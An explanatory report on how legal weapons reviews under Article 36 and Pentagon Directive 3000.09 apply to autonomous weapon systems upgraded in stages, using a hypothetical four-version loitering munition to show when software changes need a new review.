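# Verifying legal and ethical compliance of weapon systems whose autonomy increases in stages

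## Weapons that gain autonomy in steps, and the checks they must pass

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Armed forces usually acquire this ability gradually, by upgrading the software of a weapon they already own to do jobs the crew used to do. The software might first hold the camera on a target and, some years later, choose the target. Each new version raises again the question of whether soldiers can use the weapon within the law of armed conflict and any ethical limits their state has declared. Answering it requires both engineers and lawyers, who work with rules written for human commanders. Engineers can measure how often a machine mistakes a tractor for a tank, but not whether civilian harm is "excessive".

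### Autonomy by function

To attack a vehicle, a person or a program has to work out what it is (identify), choose it as the target (select) and apply force to it (engage). Software can take over any of these tasks separately, as well as related ones such as flying to the area or keeping a moving object in view. *Increasing complexity* (Kayser and Pletsch, 2023), a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, therefore describes autonomy as a function that designers can add to a tank, a ship or an aircraft. Few people object to a missile that navigates by itself, but more object to one that picks its own target.

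The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war, considers a weapon autonomous if it selects and engages targets itself. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), such a weapon, once activated, applies force when its sensors detect something that fits a "target profile", a generalised description such as the shape or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore does not know in advance exactly which object the weapon will strike, or when or where. Software that only steers the weapon, or locks on to a target that a person has already defined, does not make it autonomous in this sense.

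A recent strike shows how finely functions can be divided between people and AI. Asia Times, citing the New York Times, described a Russian drone that hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 and killed three civilians. People had programmed the drone to fly to the station, and an AI system chose the precise aim point on the approach, probably the propane tanks. Whether the drone counts as an autonomous weapon depends on whether its "target" was the station or the tanks. It is more useful to ask which functions people and the AI system each performed than to argue over the label.

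Official definitions share the main elements of the ICRC's but differ in detail. The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Lundgren and Wood (2026) argue in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that such wording is too broad for most purposes because it covers landmines and missile interceptors that have existed for decades. In 2025, states negotiating at the United Nations under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons argued over adding the word "identify", which Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* listed among the most debated issues of that week's meeting. The addition could narrow the definition, because a state might argue that it excludes any weapon whose targets a person helps identify. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the expert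 group on lethal autonomous weapons, nevertheless includes "identify" alongside "select" and "engage", and adds that a weapon still meets the definition if an operator has set the parameters of its targets.

The group adopted its final report by consensus in early September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. Shortly before, according to an automatic, unofficial United Nations transcript, the chair stated for the record that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended, and that it includes a weapon that chooses objects from within a class of targets. The chair distinguished such a class from a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation, that the attackers have picked out themselves. None of this is binding yet. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the convention's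 review conference in November did not produce a mandate to negotiate a treaty, with the United States and Russia opposed.

### How autonomy arrives

Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014), in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, expected capabilities to grow "one small automated step at a time". In their example, a robot first looks for the signatures of enemy weapons and alerts an operator, who decides whether to fire. In a later design, the robot attacks unless the operator vetoes it. Later still, it fires on its own and asks for authorisation only when it estimates that damage to civilians will exceed some level. They also thought the boundary between a highly automated weapon and an autonomous one was very thin and, in practice, unstable. The three lawyers opposed a ban on autonomous weapons, but their observation about the steps does not depend on that conclusion.

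The history of guided weapons fits the pattern reasonably well. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, traces it from the AIM-9, a heat-seeking air-to-air missile first used in combat in 1958, through the laser-guided weapons of the Vietnam War to the satellite-guided ones of the 1991 Gulf War. The Army Tactical Missile System (ATACMS) is a clearer case of one weapon changing. Its first version scattered unguided bomblets. The US Army then designed a version to carry six submunitions called BAT, each able to search for an armoured vehicle and attack it. This change of payload would have moved the choice of the individual vehicle from people to software. Operators would still have selected the group of vehicles to aim at, so on the UN chair's reading a BAT strike on one chosen tank column probably falls outside the definition.

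Phalanx is a radar-directed gun that defends warships against incoming missiles. Kayser and Pletsch explain that weapons of this kind raised few legal worries because they are static, the user is beside them and can switch them off, and their target profile is simple, since very little in the sky resembles a missile. A later version, Block 1B, added an infrared camera so that crews could also use the gun against small boats and helicopters. Telling a hostile boat from a fishing boat is much harder than recognizing a missile. An upgrade can therefore remove a reason for confidence in a weapon without making it more autonomous.

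### A munition in four versions

A hypothetical loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and then dives on a target, illustrates the steps. It has four versions, all with the same airframe, camera and warhead. A "version" is a configuration of hardware and software that enters service with a defined set of autonomous functions. Any numbers in the example are illustrative, because the law sets no numerical error rate.

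| Version | Who identifies the target | Who selects it | Who approves the attack | Who can abort | Autonomous weapon system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator, from the video | Operator | Operator, who also guides the strike | Operator, up to impact | No |
| 2 | Operator | Operator | Operator, before any loss of the link | Operator while the radio link works; nobody after it drops | No |
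| 3 | Software proposes vehicles; operator checks them | Operator, from the proposals | Operator, for each vehicle | Operator while the link works | No |
| 4 | Software | Software, within an approved class of vehicle | Commander approves the class, area and time in advance; nobody approves each attack | Operator while the link works; otherwise only the preset limits end the search | Yes |

In Version 1, the attack fails if the radio link is lost. Version 2 keeps tracking the vehicle that the operator chose and completes the attack without the link, which is the ICRC's case of locking on to a pre-defined target. The operator has decided everything about that strike except whether to call it off in the last seconds. In Version 3, the software first searches for targets and the operator then responds to its suggestions. The operator still formally makes the decision, but may do little more than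 press a button when hurried. Only Version 4 meets the definition of an autonomous weapon system, because the commander fixes the class of target but the software determines which vehicle within that class to strike.

### Three rules for every attack

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs how parties to a conflict may fight. Three of its rules apply to attacks.

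Distinction means that attackers may aim only at military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A tank qualifies by its nature, but other objects qualify only through their use. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian service. The bus looks the same on camera in both roles, and a target profile built from shape and heat can capture what an object is much more easily than how people are currently using it. The ICRC therefore wants to limit autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature.

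Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The commander makes this judgement before the attack, using the information available at the time. However well Version 4 recognises enemy lorries, recognition alone can't settle whether striking one is proportionate. The strike may be lawful if the lorry is alone on a road, but may be a crime if it has stopped beside a queue of people at a well.

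Precautions are the practical steps that the law requires of people who plan and carry out attacks. They must do everything feasible to check that the target is a military objective, choose means and timing that spare civilians, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that it would break either of the other rules. Version 2 already makes this last duty harder to meet, because once the link drops, nobody can stop the munition if a bus pulls up beside the vehicle.

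The GGE on LAWS's rolling text places the obligations of IHL on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". The ICRC concludes from this that, because the commander of an autonomous weapon cannot know which object will trigger a strike, the commander must judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole time it is active, allowing for foreseeable changes. For Version 4, this is manageable over empty desert for twenty minutes (an illustrative figure) but close to impossible over a town for a day. Not every state accepts how far the ICRC takes the point. Türkiye told the UN group in September 2026 that the words "human judgement" and "control" create no standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct human control. Neither position addresses the separate ethical objection that a machine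 should not choose whom to kill, even when all three rules are satisfied.

### The duty to review new weapons

The three rules apply to each attack. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, applies earlier, when a state is still deciding whether to have the weapon. Each state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether the Protocol, or any other international law that binds the state, would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Lawyers call this examination a legal review, a weapons review or an Article 36 review.

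Boulanin (2015), in *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy*, explains that reviewers consider a weapon's normal or expected use and need not foresee every possible misuse. They typically proceed in three steps. They first check whether a treaty or customary rule already bans or restricts this kind of weapon, as with blinding lasers. If none does, they apply the general prohibitions on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, cannot distinguish military from civilian objects, or do severe and lasting damage to the environment. For an autonomous weapon, Boulanin adds the question of whether it can comply with distinction, proportionality and precautions. Where no rule decides the matter, reviewers turn to the Martens clause, which appeals to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience and whose legal force is disputed. The loitering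 munition would pass the first step in all four versions. Almost all the difficulty with Version 4 arises in the second step, because the answer depends on the surroundings in which soldiers will use the weapon. Reviewers can approve it with conditions, which then go into the operating procedures or rules of engagement.

Article 36 does not prescribe how a state should conduct the review, and no international body checks whether it has done so. Jevglevskaja, in *International Law and Weapons Review*, counted 174 states parties to the Protocol at the time of writing but could confirm a review process in only about twenty states; the ICRC had found nine in 2006. India, Israel, Türkiye and the United States were among the states outside the Protocol, though the United States had signed it without ratifying. Boulanin notes an argument that the duty to review binds every state, including those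 outside the Protocol. Türkiye rejected any such duty in its September statement, insisting that each state conducts reviews according to its own obligations.

The United States reviews its weapons although it is outside the Protocol. The practice dates from 1974, three years before the Protocol existed, and a Pentagon order, Directive 5000.01, requires it today (Wood and Hamilton, 2026, *Winning by the Rules*). It is called "policy" because the government does not trace it to Article 36. The reason for the reviews is practical. A state outside the Protocol must still obey the treaties it has joined and the customary law of war, both of which prohibit certain weapons, and it is far cheaper to discover a prohibition before equipping an army than after. Israel, also outside the Protocol, presented its approach to reviews at the UN in 2016.

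### Four checks with different questions

Saying that a weapon has "passed review" can mean several things. Wood and Hamilton distinguish three American processes, and safety certification is a fourth.

In the legal review, government lawyers ask whether international law would prohibit the weapon's expected use. They depend on others for the facts, so Boulanin recommends consulting operational, medical and technical experts from early in the procurement. A favourable opinion does not make any particular attack lawful, so the commander must still apply the three rules to each attack.

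Some states also require policy approval for autonomous weapons. In the United States, Directive 3000.09 requires senior defence officials to check, before development and again before fielding, whether such a weapon satisfies the department's policy. They can reject a weapon that lawyers have cleared. Wood and Hamilton think time pressure is greatest at this stage, and some reformers want to shorten the approval process.

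Test organisations use trials and simulations to establish what the weapon can do and where it fails. In the United States, each armed service has an operational test agency that runs trials under realistic conditions, and a Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), oversees major programmes. In 2018, DOT&E reported on the lethality, survivability, operational effectiveness and suitability of a modified ATACMS missile that the army wanted to field. These categories cover military performance. A lawyer reviewing Version 4 would also want to know how often it mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones, which testers will measure only if someone asks them to. The draft UN report came closer to meeting the lawyer's needs. According to the ICRC's working paper, it says that states should test in realistic and variable environments and make sure that the identification,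 selection and engagement functions are adequately predictable and reliable.

In safety certification, engineers and review boards assess whether a fault could cause an accident that injures the weapon's own crew or bystanders. For example, a warhead might arm in its crate, or a motor might ignite when someone drops it. The US Navy has a standing board for this, the Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board. The American military standard on system safety, MIL-STD-882E, also grades software by how much control it has over hazardous functions, and requires the most rigour where the software can act with no opportunity for a person to intervene. Version 4 would attract more scrutiny than Version 1 for that reason alone. However, a munition can be safe to store, carry and launch and still hit a school bus because its software directed it there.

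A weapon can pass one of the four checks and still fail another. A chemical shell is illegal even if it is reliable and safe, and a lawful munition may be useless. But the checks share evidence, and three engineering terms describe what that evidence is supposed to establish.

- **Verification** is showing that a system meets its requirements.
- **Validation** is showing that those requirements fit the intended use.
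- **Certification** is an authority's formal decision that a defined version meets a stated standard.

A system can pass verification and still fail validation. DOT&E (2015) reported that the P-8A, a US Navy patrol aircraft, could comply with every one of its key performance requirements and still have significant shortfalls in its mission. The requirements covered supporting qualities such as reliability, radios and the capacity to carry weapons, so the office warned that, in the extreme, a contractor could meet them all with an aeroplane that had no mission capability whatsoever. The same problem could arise with the loitering munition. Engineers might verify that Version 4 recognises military lorries in open country at midday, as its requirements specify, and the army might then send it over a market town at dusk. The test results would be accurate, but the commander could learn very little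 from them about how the munition would perform there.

Certification applies to a single version of a system, so a certificate for Version 3 does not cover Version 4, even if the two share most of their hardware. Under the US rules in *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, a guide from DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, upgrades that materially change a fielded system's performance go back to the operational test agency. Machine learning makes this requirement burdensome. Armed forces have good reason to retrain a recognition model on new images from the front, but Wood and Hamilton warn that small changes to the data or the training process can shift a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to trace. They add that testing the new model can take longer than its supplier needs to build the next one.

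## Deciding whether an upgrade needs a new legal review

A legal opinion, like a certificate, covers only the weapon as the reviewers examined it. Software can change every few weeks, and no legal office could repeat a full review for every patch. But it can't approve every patch without review either, because a patch could turn Version 3 of the loitering munition into Version 4. Somebody has to decide which changes need a new review, and if they miss one, an army ends up using a weapon that no lawyer has examined in its current form.

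### Why small steps strain a review

Reviewers rely on facts about the weapon, such as what its warhead does to people nearby, where it will fly and for how long, and what the operator can see and stop. From Version 3 on, they also rely on how well the software distinguishes military vehicles from civilian ones. An upgrade that changes any of these facts removes part of the basis for the earlier conclusion, even though the approval stays on file unchanged.

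The problem grows as changes accumulate. Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that Version 4 starts with a search limit of 20 minutes and that the army extends the limit by a fifth in each of five updates, to about 50 minutes. Each update also includes a retrained recognition model, and each retraining raises the false-target rate (the share of civilian objects shown to the system that it classifies as targets) by 0.3 percentage points, from 1 per cent to 2.5 per cent over the five updates. If a civilian vehicle comes into view every two minutes, the munition meets 10 of them per flight at first and 25 after the fifth update. Provided that the errors are independent and no military vehicle turns up first, the chance that it mistakes at least one civilian vehicle for a target rises from about 10 per cent to about 47 per cent. A reviewer who compared each update only with the one before would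 see just a slightly longer flight and a slightly worse model each time.

Other changes take little engineering but raise major legal questions. Engineers can describe Version 3's software as a set of operating states (searching, proposing a vehicle, waiting for approval, attacking) and a state transition matrix, a table showing which state can follow which. In Version 3, the munition can start attacking only after waiting for approval. To make Version 4, a programmer might only need to allow one more transition, from searching straight to attacking. The airframe, camera, warhead and recognition model could stay the same. But the reviewers of Version 3 could assume that a person would look at each vehicle and judge it. For Version 4, they have to ask whether the software, within the limits the commander sets, picks out lawful targets reliably enough for the commander to stay within the law.

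Test results also go out of date when engineers retrain a recognition model. The new model may do better on the vehicles that prompted the retraining but worse on others that nobody thought to check. Reviewers therefore can't assume that the earlier results fully apply to the new model. How far they apply is partly a statistical question.

A weapon can become autonomous without new code. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, a family of drones from the American company Anduril. The drones can recognise and track targets by themselves, and by some measures they could count as autonomous weapons. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decides whether to attack each target. An army that rewrote that procedure could turn something like Version 3 into something like Version 4 without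 changing the software. A review process that starts only when engineers deliver an update would miss the change.

### Sorting the changes

Each state has to devise its own method for deciding which upgrades need a new legal review. A workable method begins by listing the changes under six headings.

| Heading | What reviewers need to know |
|---|---|
| Function | Which tasks the software now performs, or performs differently |
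| Target class | Which kinds of object it can propose or attack |
| Operating envelope (the approved conditions of use) | Whether the place, duration, weather or presence of civilians differs |
| Human role | What the operator and commander can still see, decide and stop |
| Training data | Which images engineers added or removed, and which test results predate the new model |
| Effects | Whether blast, fragments or injuries differ |

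Reviewers then compare the new version with the previous one, to see what this upgrade changed, and with the baseline, to see how much the weapon has changed since its last full legal review. The baseline is the version that went through that review, together with its evidence. In the illustrative case of the five updates, only the comparison with the baseline would have revealed that the search time and the error rate had both grown two and a half times.

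An upgrade may need no new legal review, a partial review or a full one. No review is needed if the upgrade changes none of the facts on which the legal opinion relied, as with a clearer battery gauge, though a lawyer should still record the reason. If some of those facts have changed but the legal questions have not, a partial review reopens only the parts of the opinion that relied on the changed facts. A full review is necessary when software takes over any of a person's work in identifying, selecting or engaging targets, when the target class or the weapon's effects are new, or when smaller changes have added up so that the reviewers could not honestly sign the original opinion again.

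Training data is the hardest heading to judge from a description. An engineer may sincerely call a retraining "minor" because it added only 500 images (an illustrative figure), but the number of images is a poor guide to how the retrained model will respond to a bus. A new model should therefore never be classed as "no review" solely because the engineers say the change is minor. Before deciding which outcome applies, the lawyer needs to see the old and new models' results on the same test images, broken down by type of civilian vehicle.

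The programme office knows the upgrade best, but its delivery date gives it a strong incentive to find that nothing important has changed. Engineers can fill in the list, while a lawyer outside the programme decides whether the upgrade needs a new review and can ask for more evidence.

### The munition's three upgrades

Applied to the loitering munition, the method gives a different answer for Version 2 than for the versions after it.

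| Version | Changed since the previous version | Changed since the last full review | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New weapon | No earlier review | Full review; Version 1 becomes the baseline |
| 2 | Software completes the attack if the link drops, and nobody can then abort | The same | Partial review |
| 3 | Software searches and proposes vehicles | Software searches and proposes vehicles, and also completes attacks without the link | Full review; Version 3 becomes the baseline |
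| 4 | Software selects and attacks without approval of each vehicle | The same | Full review |

For Version 2, reviewers can keep most of their opinion on Version 1, because the warhead is the same and the operator still finds the vehicle, checks it and orders the attack. They need to re-examine whether the tracker can jump to another vehicle when dust or a bridge hides the first, and how the duty to call off an unlawful attack applies if the attack becomes unlawful after the link is lost. They might address the second point with a condition, such as requiring the munition to abandon the attack if more than ten seconds of flight (an illustrative limit) remain when the link drops. Limiting the review in this way is a judgement call, and a stricter office could argue that guiding the weapon to its target is part of engaging it and order a full review.

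Version 3 shows why the baseline matters. It only adds suggestions to Version 2, and the operator can still reject them. But the operator has lost two safeguards that supported each other in Version 1. An operator of Version 1 who had picked the wrong vehicle could notice the mistake during the dive and steer away. In Version 3, the software may suggest the wrong vehicle, a hurried operator may accept it, and the link may then fail before anyone notices. Neither upgrade creates that sequence alone, so a review limited to the recognition software could easily miss it.

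The case for a full review of Version 4 would hold even if its recognition model and test results were identical to Version 3's. A false proposal from Version 3 is a nuisance that the operator should catch, but in Version 4 the same error ends in an attack, so the same test results would have to be judged against a different standard.

### What existing rules count as a change

Article 36 applies to a "new" weapon but does not define the word. The ICRC's 2006 guide to weapons reviews includes an existing weapon that has been "modified in a way that alters its function", and one that was modified after passing a review. States known to review weapons generally read "new" similarly. British guidance from 2016, for example, covers modifications that alter a weapon's behaviour in a way that may matter legally. This test is sensible but somewhat circular, since deciding whether a change matters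 legally is already a small legal review.

American rules are more specific, but they set different thresholds for a new review. Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, two US Army officers, summarise several of them in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. Directive 2311.01, which establishes the Pentagon's law-of-war programme, requires a legal review of all new or modified weapons. Army Regulation 27-53 has a higher threshold. If soldiers modify a fielded weapon in a way that substantially changes its intended use or anticipated effects, the original legal opinion lapses and the army's National Security Law Division must review the weapon again.

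Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), has the most detailed list of changes that require a new approval, though it governs the policy approval, not the legal review. A modified version of an approved autonomous weapon needs a new approval if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ "substantially", so that the weapon falls outside the earlier approval.

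| Rule | Change that triggers it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC's reading of Article 36 | Altered function, or any modification after a review | Legal review |
| British guidance | Altered behaviour that may matter legally | Legal review |
| Directive 2311.01 | Any modification | Legal review |
| Army Regulation 27-53 | Substantial change in intended use or anticipated effects | Old opinion lapses; central army office reviews again |
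| Directive 3000.09 | Substantial difference in any of the five listed respects, beyond the earlier approval | New approval by senior officials, before development and before fielding |

The wording matters most for software. Retraining a recognition model doesn't change the munition's intended use or its warhead's effects, so it doesn't meet the army's threshold, read literally, even if the new model mistakes buses for troop carriers. Hitting buses could be considered an effect, but "anticipated effects" more naturally refers to what the weapon does to whatever it hits. Directive 3000.09 covers this case better because it lists algorithms and environments. However, it gives no measure for "substantially" and doesn't include the human role among its five headings. Cutting the operator's time to veto an attack from thirty seconds to three (illustrative figures) might fit under "algorithms",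 or it might not be covered.

### How the Pentagon's directive treats the four versions

Directive 3000.09 does not apply to munitions that an operator guides by hand, so it does not cover Version 1. It covers Version 2 as a "semi-autonomous" weapon, a category that includes weapons that home in on a target the operator has selected. Version 3 is also semi-autonomous, because software in this category may find potential targets and point them out, provided that the operator keeps control of the decision to select. Semi-autonomous weapons still need an ordinary legal review, but not the senior officials' approval. Acquisition officials are supposed to document why a weapon qualifies as semi-autonomous, before development and again before fielding.

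Version 4 needs senior approval twice, because it is an autonomous weapon made by modifying a non-autonomous one. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development. Among other things, they check that the design leaves commanders "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", that the weapon will finish its attacks within the intended time and area or else stop or ask for instructions, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. The second approval comes before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition taking the place of the one for research. By then the full legal review must be finished, and there must be a way to monitor changes in the weapon's environment, data and use.

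The directive exempts some autonomous weapons from this process. A supervised system that targets only objects, not people, is exempt if it defends a crewed ship or an occupied base against incoming missiles, or if it protects deployed uncrewed vehicles. Weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects are also exempt. Version 4 searches an area for vehicles to attack and fits none of these exemptions. An exempt defensive system could lose its exemption if an upgrade made it search for launchers beyond the horizon.

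The boundary between Versions 3 and 4 matters a good deal, and under the directive it depends on what the army intends. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that the operator has selected, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but the glossary excludes general classes of targets and particular models of tank from that term. Version 4's "approved class" therefore clearly makes it autonomous. Just Security describes a harder case. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones may then search the area for individual tanks that supposedly came from the formation, they would be doing much the same as Version 4. An upgrade that let Version 2 search again after losing its vehicle would raise this problem on a smaller scale, and engineers might well list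 it as an improvement to the tracker.

Intention also determines whether a dormant ability triggers senior review. The army could install Version 4's software, forbid its use without approval of each target, and describe the weapon as semi-autonomous. Senior review would become necessary only when the army intended to use the autonomous mode. Under the reading that the chair of the UN expert group put on record in 2026, a weapon is classified by what it can do, so this one would count as autonomous from the day the software was installed. The chair's reading is safer for deciding when to review an upgrade, because reviewers would examine the autonomous mode before a single order could put it into use.

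Separate rules govern retesting, and they apply to semi-autonomous weapons too. After a weapon's first operational trials, any further change must go through suitable testing to make sure that critical safety features have not degraded. Testers must also look for new operating states, and each new or revised state gets additional tests as DOT&E directs. A change to the state transition matrix may require a new operational test of the whole system. The single added transition that turns Version 3 into Version 4 would be a clear candidate for such a test. Even if the design has stayed the same, the armed service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in its surroundings that call for more testing, such as a munition's move from the desert to a town.

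In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four senior officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the approval process. The waiver does not cover the armed services' separate duty to have lawyers review a modification. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit its use of waivers and make the reviews transparent. A legislative provision summarised by ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, would require the Secretary of Defense to notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days, with the reasons and expected duration. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) found the department "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive or to which weapons.

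### The pending update, and Geneva

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. The deadline passed on 3 September. By early December there was no public report of a new version, though one may exist. The 2023 text therefore remains the best available guide to the American rules, but it may soon be replaced.

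The memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and for rigorous testing, but it does not name any clause of the directive to cut or keep. A week after the signing, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a hurried update. He asked what safeguards would accompany any revision that sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force.

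The annual review may matter as much as the first update. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive has never before had a fixed revision cycle. For a weapon that changes in steps, both the weapon and the directive will now be changing. Version 4 might be approved under one year's text and receive its next software update under another's, and the memorandum leaves open whether the earlier approval would still count. An army that keeps a proper baseline would at least know which version of the directive its evidence was meant to satisfy.

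According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Senate committee's defence bill for 2027 would write the "appropriate levels of human judgment" standard into law, so the Pentagon could no longer revise it alone. The House committee's bill would extend the directive to mission planning, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reported. That extension would cover changes that a review of the munition alone would miss. For example, if the operator of Version 1 starts taking targets from a list that an AI system has drawn up at headquarters, software has taken over part of the work of identifying targets, even though the munition has not changed.

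Better rules do not guarantee compliance. Under the 2023 directive, approval depends on consistency with the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which include traceable methods and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, describes an October 2026 report by a congressional watchdog in which officials said the department's AI weapons and projects do not always closely follow its AI guidelines.

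No international rule will soon settle when an upgrade needs a review. The UN conference in Geneva in November 2026 gave the expert group two more years to draft an international instrument on autonomous weapons, Jurist reported. States will decide whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework only after it is drafted. The civil society coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding text, but decisions under the convention require consensus. Until at least the end of 2028, whether a retrained model counts as a "new" weapon will depend mostly on the country that retrained it.

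### Weapons that learn after fielding

So far, people have decided on every change, but some future weapons may change themselves. A system with offline learning learns its behaviour during development and stays fixed until engineers release a new version. A system with online learning, also called in-situ learning, keeps adjusting in use, so a munition may behave differently after a month at the front.

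Taken literally, Article 36 would require reviewers to assess a weapon before it enters service, even if it will keep learning afterwards. They would have to foresee everything it might encounter, everything it might learn as a result, and whether each new behaviour would be lawful. This is probably impossible for all but the most tightly restricted systems. Many weapons lawyers have therefore favoured periodic reviews after fielding. They reason that a weapon that has learned a new behaviour is in effect a modified weapon, and modified weapons need review anyway.

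A review that covers only what a weapon has already learned comes too late for the people it attacked before the review. Periodic reviews can therefore satisfy Article 36 only if each one covers the weapon's current behaviour and every behaviour it might reasonably pick up before the next review. If reviewers can't predict that far ahead, they must either schedule the next review sooner or restrict what the weapon can learn. The acceptable interval depends on the legal risk of what the weapon can learn. A system that adjusts only its fuel use could go a long time between reviews, while one that adjusts how it recognises tanks might not be reviewable at all.

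One way to restrict learning is to distinguish better performance of the same task from new behaviour. A gun that learns to aim slightly ahead of a moving vehicle still does what reviewers approved, only more accurately. If it learned to fire when civilians were closer than the original review had assumed, it would need a new review even if its hit rate improved. Under this approach, a system needs a new review if its learning increases the risk of unlawful conduct or creates a new kind of risk.

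This distinction is useful but harder to apply than it looks. Version 4 might learn to favour lorries parked beside buildings because they are easier to hit than moving ones. More of its strikes would then land next to houses, but the change would look like an ordinary improvement because the task would be the same and the success rate higher. Someone would have to measure the risk to civilians to find out that it had risen, and that measurement is a large part of a review. A system could report its own changes and flag those that seem to need review, but then the decision to call a lawyer would depend on the software that had changed.

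Weapons that learn in the field are harder to review when there are many of them. If 300 munitions (an illustrative figure) each learn from their own flights, the army soon has 300 slightly different weapons, and reviewers may be unable to reach them during a war. For target recognition, the practical answer is to replace online learning with offline learning. The munitions record what they see, engineers retrain one model at a base, testers check it, and the army issues it to the whole fleet as a numbered version. The weapons adapt more slowly, but lawyers have a definite version to review.

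### Tyres on tanks, and who should do the review

McKee and Colclough describe a scenario that lawyers and technical experts discussed at a symposium in May 2025. An enemy puts tyres on its tanks, and the sensors of an autonomous targeting system stop recognising them as military objectives. Engineers respond with a software update. The enemy then tries something else, and the cycle starts again. McKee and Colclough argue that an army may need to update its weapons in hours, not weeks or months, to keep up. They point to Ukraine, where each side already responds quickly to the other's inventions, and warn that a single central office for repeat reviews could not match that pace.

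A munition that fails to recognise a tank with tyres on it is a military problem but puts no civilian in danger. The legal risk comes with the update, which teaches the model that a large object covered in tyres may be a tank. Farmers use old tyres to weigh down the plastic sheets over heaps of animal feed, and scrap dealers carry tyres by the lorryload. Only the training data has changed under the six headings, so a partial review should be enough. It should mainly establish how often the new model attacks civilian objects with tyres on them. If nobody has pictures of such objects to test the model on, the update isn't ready.

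The existing American rules on when a new review is needed lead to different results here. The munition is still intended to destroy tanks and its effects are the same, so the old legal opinion probably remains valid under the army regulation. Directive 3000.09 lists enemy countermeasures and algorithms among its triggers, so an update to Version 4 might have to go back to the senior officials, unless their first approval was broad enough to cover disguised tanks. McKee and Colclough want the army to define more strictly what counts as a substantial modification, and to decide when retraining on new enemy tactics requires a new review.

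Three proposals have been made to speed up the process. First, legal advisers in the units could carry out preliminary reviews. Final approval would move up the legal chain as the weapon matures, and lower levels would have more authority during combat operations. Second, the army could delegate some kinds of review to the commander and legal staff of a theatre of war. In one variant, headquarters would review the base system, and lawyers in the theatre would review modifications to it. Third, the central office could keep the decision but set up a streamlined board to fast-track urgent cases, with AI-assisted screening to sort the queue. Lawyers could also start earlier, for instance by working inside the firms that write the updates.

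There are good reasons to keep reviews central. Few military lawyers can interpret the test results of a recognition model, so spreading them across brigades would leave most units without one. A unit's legal adviser also works beside the commander who wants the update tonight, and may find it harder to refuse than a lawyer in Washington would. Most important, when a weapon changes in steps, someone has to review the changes together. If one theatre approves the tyre update, another a longer search time and a third a new camera setting, each may be right about its own change, but nobody has examined the combination. The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which Breaking Defense described in 2023 as a central clearinghouse, brings together policy officials, engineers, testers and lawyers to consider such questions. But it advises on senior approvals and was hardly designed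 to answer within hours.

There is political pressure to approve weapons faster. In November 2026 Hegseth issued a corrected version of a memo meant to reform the long approval process for counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). These weapons are a comparatively easy case when their targets have nobody aboard, although debris and missed shots can still hurt people below. A shorter process that suits them would not necessarily suit a munition that attacks lorries.

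Of the three proposals, central review of the base system with delegated review of modifications seems the most promising, provided that headquarters decides in advance which modifications to delegate. Reviewers in the theatre could handle retraining on a new disguise for an approved vehicle type, using a fixed set of test images that every new model must pass. Headquarters would still review changes to the target class, the human role or the warhead. Local reviewers would enter every approval in a shared record, so that headquarters could compare the current version with the baseline and recall the weapon for a full review when the accumulated differences became substantial.

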